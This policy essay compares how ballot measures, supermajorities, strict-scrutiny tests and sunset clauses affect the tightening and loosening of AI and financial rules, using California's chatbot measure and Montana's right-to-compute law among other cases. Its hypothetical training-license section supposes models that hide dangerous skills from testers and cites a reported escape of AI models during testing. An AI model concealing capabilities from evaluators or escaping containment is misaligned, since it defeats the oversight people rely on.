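Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, was the first to charge that OpenAI's December text would make the law "exceptionally difficult to modify or strengthen". In the same statement, quoted in Wolffe's *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*, he called the text an attempt to "freeze future efforts" in California. He called the merged measure a significant breakthrough but still objected that it would set an "unnecessarily high-bar" for later revision, CalMatters reported.

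The merged measure was a proposed statute, although CalMatters described it as an amendment to the state constitution, which would have been very hard to revise. *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office's official review, calls it a "proposed statutory initiative". The legislature could therefore have changed it without a popular vote, provided the change passed by a two-thirds vote and furthered the measure's purposes. California's default rule is stricter and requires voters to approve every amendment to an initiative.

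John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), raised the same worry about new hazards. "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two," he said in an interview LAist carried. In a February 4 letter to legislative leaders, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) argued that the two-thirds vote and the purposes test would limit the legislature's ability to strengthen the law just when new risks were emerging. They said these "handcuffs" gave AI developers certainty at the public's expense.

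Taken literally, the criticism covers only half of the clause. The measure would also have stopped a later legislature from weakening the protections, which is an advantage in a state where AI companies lobby heavily. The critics' argument therefore depends on how strong the protections were to begin with and how courts would interpret the measure's purposes.

The protections had gaps that new evidence might well have exposed. The duty to assess and reduce risks covered "severe harm", which the text limited to serious physical injury from self-harm, suicide (completed or attempted) or violent threats, so it excluded lasting psychological damage without physical injury. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct or for submitting false information. A $1,000 penalty would matter to a large AI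 company only if the attorney general could count a great many violations.

A bill that the legislature was considering at the same time gives a measure of how much stricter the protections could have been. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in late June:

- It covered severe psychological harm, financial harm, discrimination and serious intrusions on privacy, as well as physical harm.
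- Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families could also sue, including for punitive damages.
- A company had 12 hours to warn a parent whose account was linked to that of a child at substantial risk. The ballot measure required a warning "in a timely manner".
- Children could by default spend no more than an hour on one conversation and two hours a day with the chatbot. Under the ballot measure, parents could set time limits if they chose to.

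The critics overstated some of the gaps. Their letter says companies would have to warn parents only if certain that a child would suffer harm, but the filed text requires a warning when an account shows "a material risk" of severe harm. They also objected that the public would not see the audit reports, but the June version of SB 1119 kept them confidential too. The ballot measure still let individual families sue for actual harm under other state laws, though not as part of a class action.

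Courts decide whether an amendment furthers an initiative's purposes. In *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the California Supreme Court considered an insurance initiative with a similar clause, which required amendments to pass by two-thirds and further the initiative's purposes. The legislature had voted by two-thirds to exempt one type of insurance from the initiative's rate rules. The court said it would uphold an amendment if any reasonable reading showed that it furthered the initiative's purposes, but it still struck down the exemption. The case supports the sponsors because the clause stopped an amendment that weakened the initiative, and the generous standard would help lawmakers defend one that strengthened it.

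Some ways of tightening the merged measure would probably have passed this test. Adding psychological injury to the definition of severe harm fits the stated purpose of keeping children's use of AI safe, and another purpose already covers emotional dependence. A right for families to sue over the new duties would have been riskier, because one of the purposes is for the attorney general to enforce the requirements, and the text makes that power exclusive. An outright ban on companion chatbots for minors would have been even harder to defend, because one of the measure's goals is for parents to be able to monitor and limit a child's use, and it endorses a "balanced approach" that supports economic progress.

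A lawmaker responding to a new danger would have faced different obstacles depending on the response. A two-thirds vote would have been enough to make a duty already in the measure stricter. A new kind of remedy might have survived in court, but a company could have challenged it. The only safe way to pass a response that contradicted one of the measure's purposes would have been another statewide vote.

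The sponsors didn't answer this argument directly. Common Sense Media told reporters that the measure would be "the strongest, most comprehensive youth AI safety law in the country", whether voters or lawmakers passed it, according to LAist. Common Sense Media (2026), announcing the merger, stressed urgency and promised to use both the legislature and the ballot. It compared AI with social media, where companies had "used our kids as guinea pigs". The sponsors had a reasonable case, because the governor had vetoed a strict bill that the legislature passed in 2025, and a measure that bypassed the governor might have looked better than waiting for another try. They could also cite the measure's findings, which call for standards that keep pace with technology. These reasons don't explain why Common Sense Media needed to give up the simple majority in its own first draft. The identical wording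 suggests that the higher threshold came from OpenAI.

### The measure's end and the law that followed

The measure never reached the voters. On February 12, 2026, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) and the AI policy group Encode welcomed OpenAI's decision not to proceed with it. The initiative was still formally active, however, and in March the privacy organization EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw it fully. By July 1, the two sponsors had "halted the effort", according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

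According to the committee's analysis, Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill built on the initiative's framework, keeping its age checks, risk assessments, parental controls and audits while adding broader definitions and stronger enforcement. The Senate passed an early version 39 to 0. The legislature gave final approval on August 31, and Newsom signed the bill on September 10.

Companies had influenced the text up to the end. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak with Newsom about the legislation in its last week. Forlini reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the negotiations, and that Anthropic avoided coverage under the law by arguing that it doesn't allow users under 18. OpenAI (2026) then wrote to Newsom in support of the bill and praised lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses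 of memory". The June version would have required children's conversations to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise.

SB 1119, as signed, holds companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including emotionally manipulative messages that isolate users from friends and family, and material that encourages self-harm. It also requires independent audits. Because SB 1119 is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can tighten it by simple majority if these duties miss something, or weaken it by the same margin. The companies that negotiated over the first version will be there to negotiate over any changes.

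The ballot measure may have helped the legislature pass a stronger bill, SB 1119, within eight months. The measure provided a detailed text, committed OpenAI publicly to age checks and audits, and gave lawmakers a reason to act before the voters did. But one sequence of events isn't enough to establish whether SB 1119 would have passed without it.

### How often two-thirds would have mattered

If lawmakers pass AI safety bills almost unanimously, as the recorded votes suggest they often do, a two-thirds requirement makes no difference. SB 1119's first vote in the California Senate was 39 to 0, 12 votes above the two-thirds mark.

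In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and have outside auditors check that they follow them. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The bill would easily have met a two-thirds requirement, which would be 40 of the 59 senators and 79 of the 118 representatives.

SB 1047 did not receive enough votes to meet the merged measure's threshold of two-thirds of all members in each house. This 2024 California bill would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm, and it divided the AI industry. The final votes were 30 to 9 in the Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly. The Senate had three votes more than the 27 needed, but the Assembly was six short of 54. Three-quarters of the Assembly members who cast a vote supported the bill, but 16 members did not vote.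 Some of them might have voted yes if their votes had been necessary.

| Bill and chamber | Votes for and against | Votes for two-thirds of all members | Would it reach two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119, Senate (early version) | 39–0 | 27 | Yes |
| California SB 1047, Senate | 30–9 | 27 | Yes |
| California SB 1047, Assembly | 48–16 | 54 | No |
| Illinois SB 315, Senate | 52–5 | 40 | Yes |
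| Illinois SB 315, House | 110–0 | 79 | Yes |

A two-thirds requirement seems to matter most for bills that impose costs a large part of the industry won't accept. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and its sponsors had also made concessions, dropping individuals' right to sue and adding protection for companies' confidential data. A near-unanimous vote can mean that lawmakers agree about a danger, or that they have already removed what opponents disliked most.

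The clause's effect also depends on party strength. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats in California's Senate and 60 of the 80 in its Assembly during the 2025–26 session, so they could reach two-thirds without Republican votes. But they could lose only three senators or six Assembly members, which gave moderates in the party leverage. The same clause would give the opposition much more power in a state with an evenly divided legislature. Bennett and colleagues pointed out that the sponsors hoped other states would copy the measure, so California's numbers may be the wrong ones to judge it by.

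In California, the governor's veto has so far been a bigger obstacle than a lack of votes. The legislature passed SB 1047 and the 2025 chatbot bill, and Newsom vetoed both. The merged measure would still have required the governor's signature for every amendment. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, the same share the measure required for an amendment, but the legislature hasn't overridden one in more than 40 years, even when one party had the seats to do it. Lawmakers are evidently more willing to vote for a bill than to override a governor's veto of it.

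### Financial regulators: equal votes and unequal exits

The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a test of whether boards of regulators respond faster than legislatures, which are slow by design. The council's voting threshold is high, and it is the same for tightening oversight as for loosening it. Congress created the council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the collapse of firms that bank regulators hadn't supervised closely. Its ten voting members include the heads of the main financial agencies, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. If the council finds that trouble at a non-bank firm could threaten the country's financial stability, it can designate the firm, which puts it under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards.

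Making or ending a designation takes a vote of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury secretary. The secretary can therefore block either decision alone. With all ten seats filled, two-thirds means seven votes, so any four members can also block either one.

The council designated the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential two months later, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. By October 2018 none of the four was still designated. They left in different ways:

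- GE Capital sold most of its business, and the council ended its designation in June 2016.
- MetLife sued. A federal judge threw out its designation in March 2016, ruling that the council had departed from its own guidance and had ignored the cost to the company. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018.
- AIG and Prudential lost the designation by votes of the council, in September 2017 and October 2018, after the Trump administration had begun to replace the members.

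The council could designate a firm only with seven votes, but a designation could end in several ways. A company that objects to its designation can go to court, while members of the public who would bear the cost of its collapse have no comparable way to demand that it be designated. Requiring as many votes to end a designation as to make one gave the designations more protection than a simple majority would have. But they lasted only until the membership changed, and a new administration can replace most of a board of agency heads within a few years. The council had designated no other non-bank firm by the end of 2025.

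Some of these exits may have been correct. GE Capital had become much smaller, which the designation was meant to encourage, and AIG had sold large parts of its business since the crisis. The equal thresholds didn't keep strict decisions in place, but this doesn't establish that the financial system was less safe as a result.

The council's other supermajority power can only loosen rules. The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that protects borrowers and other bank customers, can issue a regulation alone after the usual public comments. Two-thirds of the council, or seven members, can set it aside if it would endanger the safety of the banking system or financial stability, but they can't order the bureau to write a stricter one. The high threshold made this power hard to use. In 2017, when banking interests wanted to get rid of a rule that let customers bring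 class actions, Congress repealed it by simple majority, and the council never voted.

The rules for mid-sized banks show how a loosening can last even when loosening and tightening require the same number of votes. Dodd-Frank applied stricter standards, such as regular stress tests, to every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve impose the standards on banks with more than $100 billion. The vote was 67 to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House. Supporters argued that regional banks were paying for precautions designed for the largest banks. In 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed many standards for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

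Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first. It also faulted supervisors for acting slowly on the problems they found, and concluded that the looser rules had made supervision less effective. The review estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 17 percent short of the required stock of easily sold assets in February 2023.

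That estimate doesn't prove that the old rules would have saved the bank. A shortfall would have shown regulators a problem, but they had already identified several without forcing the bank to fix them. Banks may also meet a liquidity requirement with government bonds, which lost value too. Still, the stricter rules would have required the bank to change something earlier.

Officials approved the emergency response over one weekend, even though it needed large majorities. Protecting deposits above the normal insurance limit legally required the agreement of two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, two-thirds of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's board, and the Treasury secretary. A two-thirds vote is not very hard to get when a bank has just collapsed and others may follow.

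Rewriting the rules was slower, although it needed fewer votes. In July 2023 the bank regulators proposed stricter capital requirements for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, which would have made them count losses on some of their bonds. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal 4 to 2. Banks campaigned against it, and in September 2024 Barr announced a plan to cut it back. The regulators had finished neither this rule nor a companion proposal on long-term debt when the administration changed in January 2025. They did complete one tightening in June 2024, when the deposit insurer required large banks to provide more detailed plans for winding them down if they failed. The insurer relaxed parts of that requirement in 2025, and in November 2025 the regulators eased a capital requirement for the very largest banks.

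By the start of 2026, Congress had not restored the $50 billion threshold. The Senate's vote requirement was the same as in 2018, and the Federal Reserve could have tightened its own rules for banks above $100 billion by simple majority. But the time available and the opposition were different. The 2018 loosening followed years of lobbying by banks that each stood to save money. After the 2023 failure, regulators had less than two years before a new administration took office, and public attention faded well before the comment period ended.

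## Legal tests that only a restriction must pass

MetLife shed its designation by winning in court, without winning a single vote on the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Courts can overturn any rule this way, but if the law makes restrictions harder to defend than repeals, the effect resembles a higher vote threshold for tightening. Suppose the seven-member commission makes every decision by four votes, and a statute lets developers challenge each new restriction under a demanding test that no repeal has to meet. Four votes would then be enough to loosen a rule, but a new restriction would also have to survive that test in court if a developer challenged it.

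A majority can bargain with a fifth commissioner for a vote, but it can offer a judge only evidence and argument, and a ruling may take years. Members who expect to lose in court may not propose a restriction at all, so the number of restrictions these tests prevent is hard to count.

Strict scrutiny is the toughest test that US courts regularly use. A restriction survives it only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts mostly reserve the test for laws that burden basic rights such as free speech, or that classify people by race. In *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*, Adam Winkler (2006) reviewed the strict scrutiny decisions that federal courts published between 1990 and 2003 and found that 30 percent upheld the restriction. If a commission tightened ten rules and loosened ten, and courts upheld its restrictions at that rate, all ten loosenings would stand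 but only three tightenings would. The rate for AI rules could be higher or lower, since regulators choose which rules to write and companies choose which to challenge.

### The ordinary standard

Federal courts normally apply the same test to an agency that drops a rule as to one that adopts it. The Supreme Court settled this in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under a new president, the highway safety agency rescinded the order because carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could detach. Insurers sued, and the carmakers argued that a court should review a rescission as lightly as a decision not to regulate. The Court rejected that argument and held that an agency withdrawing a rule must examine the relevant data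 and connect the facts to its choice. All nine justices found that the agency had failed to do this because it never considered simply requiring airbags.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned a change to a stricter policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television but stopped doing so in 2004. Broadcasters wanted the Court to require a better explanation for a change of policy than for a new one, and five of the nine justices refused. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing course and give good reasons, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

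So a regulator faces the same legal question whether it tightens or loosens a rule. The same is not true when an agency never acts. Courts seldom order an agency to write a rule, and the Supreme Court observed in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that people whom a rule would protect usually have more trouble getting a court to hear their case than the companies it would bind.

### Asbestos and the "least burdensome" measure

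The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 departed from this baseline. It let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but the agency had to use the "least burdensome" measures that gave adequate protection. The act listed measures ranging from warning labels and record-keeping to a complete ban. Under this kind of requirement, called a least-restrictive-means test, the regulator must show that no milder measure would achieve the same end. The act put no matching burden on a decision to withdraw a restriction.

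EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. Asbestos fibers cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, often decades after a person breathes them in. In July 1989 the agency banned almost all products containing asbestos, in stages over seven years. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future, and would cost $450 million to $800 million.

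Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but objected that EPA had compared the ban only with having no new rules. That comparison showed at most that the ban was the better of the two, and some measure in between might have been better than either. The court required EPA to start with the least burdensome option and work upward, weighing the costs and benefits of each, until it reached one that dealt adequately with the risk. EPA also had to weigh the dangers of substitutes, such as whether cars with other brake linings would stop as well.

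If a rule covers ten products and there are six milder measures for each, the regulator must reject 60 options before it can defend a ban on all ten.

The judges also thought that parts of the ban cost far too much. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million. The court remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people over 13 years as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. But EPA had counted lives saved only up to 2000, and the court gave little weight to later benefits that the agency had not quantified. Asbestos disease takes decades to appear, so this left out much of the benefit the ban was meant to provide.

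The government didn't ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The ban survived only for new uses of asbestos and a few products that had already left the market. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that EPA had used this power to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976, none of them after 1990. American use of asbestos kept falling anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred a year by the early 2020s, partly because companies feared lawsuits from people it had made ill.

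In 2016 Congress rewrote the provision, by 403 votes to 12 in the House and a voice vote in the Senate. It removed "least burdensome" and required EPA to ignore cost when judging whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. EPA now considers cost only when choosing how to remove the risk. It issued its first ban under the new text in 2019, on paint strippers containing methylene chloride, and finished rules on five chemicals in 2024.

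The record doesn't quite support attributing the whole difference to two words. EPA had restricted few chemicals even before it lost in court, and the 2016 law also gave it deadlines, which agencies tend to respond to. Still, after ten years of work on a hazard that nobody disputed, EPA lost because it had not ruled out the milder measures one by one, and it then stopped trying for a quarter of a century.

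One of the 2024 rules banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The eight chlorine plants that used it got between five and twelve years to convert. Industry groups challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, the same court that had struck down the first one. In June 2025, under a new administration, EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule. It expected this to take about 30 months because loosening the ban required a full new rulemaking, but it dropped the plan within weeks. At the start of 2026, the ban was in force and the lawsuit was undecided.

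### Right-to-compute laws

Since 2025 several state legislatures have considered a similar test for computing. Only Montana has so far enacted a general version, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on April 16, 2025. Under the *Right to compute* section of the Montana Code Annotated (2025), any government action that restricts the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is the wording of strict scrutiny, which MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes as the highest standard courts use and one that puts the burden of proof on the government.

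The act's *Definitions* section in the Montana Code Annotated (2025) goes further by defining a compelling interest as one of the highest order "that cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". Courts usually ask first whether the government's aim is important enough and then whether a milder measure would serve it. Under Montana's definition, an interest isn't compelling if a milder measure would serve it. The outcome is the same, but the state must rule out milder measures to win even the first argument.

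The section gives four non-exhaustive examples of compelling interests: making operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure adopt a risk management policy, dealing with fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly spread deepfakes, and abating nuisances from data centers. "Computational resources" include any tool that facilitates any form of computation, digital or analog. Read literally, this includes simple manual tools such as an abacus.

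Montana's act also requires operators to have a risk management policy where an AI system that makes consequential decisions controls a power plant, water system or similar facility. The original bill would have required them to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, but MultiState reports that lawmakers removed this requirement.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, offers much the same text to other states. The central sentence and four examples in ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* match Montana's word for word. The model act omits the duty to write a risk management policy, though its preamble mentions that industry leaders worry about a "high risk to public health and safety" from some uses of powerful computing.

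New Hampshire's HB 1124 follows the model closely. The New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026) adds the state's constitutional right to privacy to the rights the bill claims to express, and it forbids government entities from restricting computing unless the restriction passes the test. A House committee backed it 15 to 0, and the full House passed it by voice vote in March 2026. The Senate sent it to interim study on May 14. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it did not become law.

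The wording is milder in the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (HB 392), which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to an interest that cannot be achieved "without burdening the lawful use of computational resources". Read literally, the quoted phrase rules out a restriction only if the state could reach its goal with no burden at all. It does not require the lightest possible burden, although a court might read that requirement into "narrowly tailored". A committee approved an amended version on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). By August the full House had not voted on it, and the bill will lapse with the two-year legislature at the end of the year.

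Idaho's S 1067 would have barred state and local governments from any law with the "express or practical effect of constraining the development, training, or use" of AI (Miller, 2025, *Senate Bill 1067*). The bill had no test that a regulator could pass to avoid the ban. Rules that apply to general-purpose technology would still have covered AI. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1067* (2025) shows no action after the bill went to a committee on February 10, 2025.

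| Measure | What a restriction must satisfy | Names less restrictive means? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | Strict scrutiny | Yes | In force since 2025 |
| ALEC model bill | Strict scrutiny | Yes | A template, not a law |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | Strict scrutiny | Yes | Sent to study in May 2026 |
| Ohio HB 392 | Strict scrutiny | No | Through committee, no House vote by August |
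| Idaho S 1067 | Nothing; a flat ban on AI-specific limits | No | No action since February 2025 |
| New Hampshire CACR 6 (constitutional) | Must not "unreasonably burden" the right | No | Rejected in January 2026 |

Supporters sometimes describe these measures as if they set the same test. Lee (2025), in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, says that Montana's law, Idaho's bill and New Hampshire's CACR 6 all require a compelling interest and the least restrictive means, but only Montana's text contains either requirement.

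### A training license under Montana's test

Suppose that in August 2027 researchers find that models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power learn to hide dangerous skills from their testers. A Montana agency with authority over public safety responds by requiring a license for any training run above that amount. A company with a data center in the state sues.

The act almost certainly applies, because its definition of government actions includes permits and it covers state agencies, cities and counties. But it describes covered restrictions with the words "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could be the legislature's description of every restriction on computing, or a condition that the company must prove in each case. New Hampshire's bill avoided this ambiguity by wording the ban differently.

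The agency might then argue that the company falls outside the act, because the act protects only "lawful purposes" and training without a license is now unlawful. That argument would probably fail, because by the same reasoning any restriction would make what it bans unlawful, and the act would protect nobody. The phrase more plausibly refers to what the person wants to do with the computer. Montana doesn't have to pass the test to stop someone from using a cluster of chips to commit fraud. But a company that trains a model to sell as a coding assistant has a lawful purpose, however dangerous the model turns out to be. The exception therefore doesn't help the state prevent accidents, which are the hazard in this example.

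Next, the state would have to prove that the hazard is real. Preventing a catastrophe would surely count as an interest of the highest order, although it isn't on the act's list. It is less clear how much proof a court would want. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a California law against selling violent video games to children. The state had psychological studies that linked the games to aggression, but they showed correlation rather than cause. The Court held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice". A few months after the discovery of a new AI hazard, ambiguous proof may be all that is available. For example, one laboratory may have found the behavior in two models and another may have failed to reproduce it.

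The state would then have to show why milder measures wouldn't do. The company's lawyers would have no trouble thinking of some.

| Milder measure | What the state would have to show |
|---|---|
| Developers report large training runs | Knowing about a run would not let the state act in time |
| Testing before release | Harm can occur before release, or the models can fool the tests |
| Stricter security during training and testing | A model or a thief could still get past the security |
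| Liability for damage | The damage could exceed what any developer could pay |
| A higher threshold, or exemptions | The hazard appears at this scale and in the exempted models too |

The state could answer some of these points. If the hazard is that models hide their skills, ordinary testing before release is a weak alternative. The escape of OpenAI's models during internal testing in July 2026 would help show that a rule applying only at release comes too late. But the company would cite the same incident to argue that the sensible remedy was a more secure test environment, and that a license to train goes much further.

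The threshold would be the hardest part of the license for the state to defend. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, so the license would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones that were trained more efficiently. To defend the number, the state would want test results from models above and below it, and developers hold most of those results. The act might not cover a duty to hand over results, if a court decided that the duty didn't restrict anyone's use of a computer. A duty to run new tests is more likely to be covered, because the act lists a "test" among the government actions it applies to.

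According to ALEC's *Communications and Technology* testimony on the New Hampshire bill, the government must justify new burdens "before they can take effect". But the ALEC model has no approval step and no section on enforcement, so in practice the license requirement would take effect and the company would ask a judge to suspend it during the case. If the agency later withdrew the requirement, nobody could use the act to challenge the withdrawal, because a repeal restricts no one's use of computers.

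The test can also remove existing rules, since the Montana definition covers old restrictions as well as new ones. A company could use it to challenge a safeguard that had been in force for years, and no vote to repeal the safeguard would be needed.

### Statutes, constitutions and the right to farm

If the Montana legislature created the license itself, the company's position would be much weaker, because one legislature can't bind the next with an ordinary statute. Lawmakers could exempt the license from the right-to-compute act, and even if they didn't, a court would probably apply the newer, more specific law. The act mainly constrains state agencies, cities and counties, which can't rewrite it.

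It would still cause a delay. Montana's legislature meets in regular session only in the early months of odd-numbered years. If the discovery came in August 2027, the next regular session would open in January 2029. Unless someone called a special session, the response would depend for 16 months on agencies and local governments, the bodies to which the test fully applies.

Ohio's bill makes this distinction explicit by defining "state agency" to exclude the General Assembly. But it also forbids agencies to "enforce" any restriction that fails the test, and an agency would have to enforce any licensing law the Assembly passed. Careful drafters of a later law would therefore include an exemption from the test to be safe.

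Supporters of the statutes claim a more permanent right. According to the *Legislative findings* in the Montana Code Annotated (2025), the state constitution's protections for property and expression "embody the notion of" a right to own and use computers. If a court agreed, the right would bind the legislature as well. But courts decide what a constitution means, and a legislature's opinion is at most persuasive.

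The sure way to bind a legislature is to amend the constitution, as North Dakota has done for farming. All 50 states have right-to-farm statutes, most of them written to protect farms from nuisance lawsuits by new neighbors. In 2012 North Dakota's voters went further and approved a constitutional amendment, with about two-thirds in favor. It guarantees "forever" the right to engage in modern farming and ranching practices, and forbids any law that abridges the right to employ "agricultural technology". The wording protects future technology as well as the technology of 2012, so it would also apply to a law against a farming hazard that scientists discover in 2040.

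Missouri's voters approved a similar right to farm in August 2014 by 2,375 votes out of almost a million. Its text is weaker because it leaves local governments' existing powers in place. In the first prominent test, a man who had grown marijuana in his basement argued that he was farming. The state supreme court rejected the argument in 2017, reasoning that voters had not meant to repeal the drug laws. Judges can evidently read such a right narrowly, but it is harder to know how many farm regulations legislators have dropped because they expected a lawsuit. In 2016 about 60 percent of Oklahoma's voters rejected a version that would have required a "compelling state interest" for any law abridging the right.

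These rights can still be repealed. North Dakota and Missouri let a simple majority of voters amend the constitution, so removing a right takes the same share of the vote as adding it. A right to compute in New Hampshire's constitution would be more secure. Citizens there can't put an amendment on the ballot, and one needs three-fifths of each house of the legislature and two-thirds of the people voting on it, so just over a third of voters could block the right's repeal.

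New Hampshire legislators considered such a constitutional amendment. The New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6 (2025) Compare Changes* (2025) shows a proposed right to use computing resources that "shall not be infringed" and a ban on laws that "unreasonably burden" it. That test sounds gentler than strict scrutiny, but the legislature could not have removed it with a later bill. A House committee opposed the amendment 17 to 0, and the House killed it on January 7, 2026. Two months later, the same House passed HB 1124, which has a stricter test, by voice vote. The amendment's loose wording may have put some members off, but a statute was also easier to agree to because they could repeal it.

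### De facto bans and unlisted hazards

Supporters of these laws worry about rules that block useful technology without banning it. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, told New Hampshire legislators that well-meant rules often require removing all risk, which results in "de facto bans on vital technologies through sheer compliance burdens". A startup that can't afford the paperwork closes or never opens, and nobody sees the product it would have made. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) adds that the test keeps government focused on "tangible, evidence-based threats" and illegal conduct, while still allowing rules against scams, deepfakes and data center nuisances.

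Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, apply the idea to the kind of rule imagined above. They count licensing tied to computing power as an infringement, and their example is California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. They concede that its thresholds would have reached only the largest developers, but fear it would have made a lower threshold easier to adopt later. They think the state should regulate harmful conduct rather than the capacity to compute.

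The worry about hidden costs is fair, and the ordinary standard does little to address it, because a court that asks only whether an agency has explained itself will uphold many wasteful rules. But the right-to-compute test doesn't measure compliance burdens either. If a court saw a $500 registration fee for a company worth billions as a restriction, the fee would face the same test as a ban. A law aimed at de facto bans could apply the stricter test only to rules that cost more than a set amount or that fall on small firms.

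Critics have mostly objected to the loss of local power. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), from a group that defends city and county authority, counts five right-to-compute proposals among the 12 bills the group was tracking, and says that most of them would set "a very high legal standard" for local action. In New Hampshire, Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) lists 96 submissions against the bill and 11 in favor. These submissions came only from people who chose to write in, so they are weak evidence of public opinion, but they make the unanimous House committee vote look less like a consensus.

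Another weakness is that the examples of compelling interests, which include fraud, deepfakes, noisy data centers and badly run infrastructure, were all familiar problems in 2025. A regulator who acts on one of them starts with the legislature's agreement that it matters. A regulator facing a hazard that nobody had thought of must also show that it matters, with less evidence and less time. Barkley and Chinault's preference for regulating conduct has the same problem, because a model may become dangerous during training, before anyone has misused it. Montana's legislature could narrow the gap in its 2027 session by adding severe hazards from AI training to the list, though the state would still have to show that no milder restriction would work.

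## Rules that expire unless they are renewed

A company that wants to remove a restriction under Montana's right-to-compute act has to go to court. If the restriction has a sunset clause, the company can just wait for it to expire, because the clause ends the rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

A sunset clause means that a law's supporters, rather than its opponents, need to win votes, even though renewal may take no more votes than passing any other bill. To end a permanent federal law, opponents must get a repeal past the House, the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold and the president. If the law has a sunset clause, supporters must get a renewal past all three, and opponents need only stop it at one point. A committee chair can do that, and so can a majority leader who declines to schedule a vote.

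The effect reverses when the expiring provision is a limit on regulation. In 1998 Congress barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. States could impose such taxes once the ban lapsed, so internet companies and their allies had to get it renewed. They succeeded repeatedly, though the ban lapsed for a few weeks in 2001 and for about a year from November 2003, and in 2016 Congress made it permanent. A ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a budget bill in July 2025, would have worked the same way, and a House draft of June 2026 contains a three-year limit of this kind.

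### The assault-weapons ban, 1994–2004

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic guns with military-style features, along with new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Both bans were to last ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, the House passed a repeal in the next Congress, but the bans stayed in place. President Bill Clinton promised a veto, and the Senate majority leader said repeal was not a priority.

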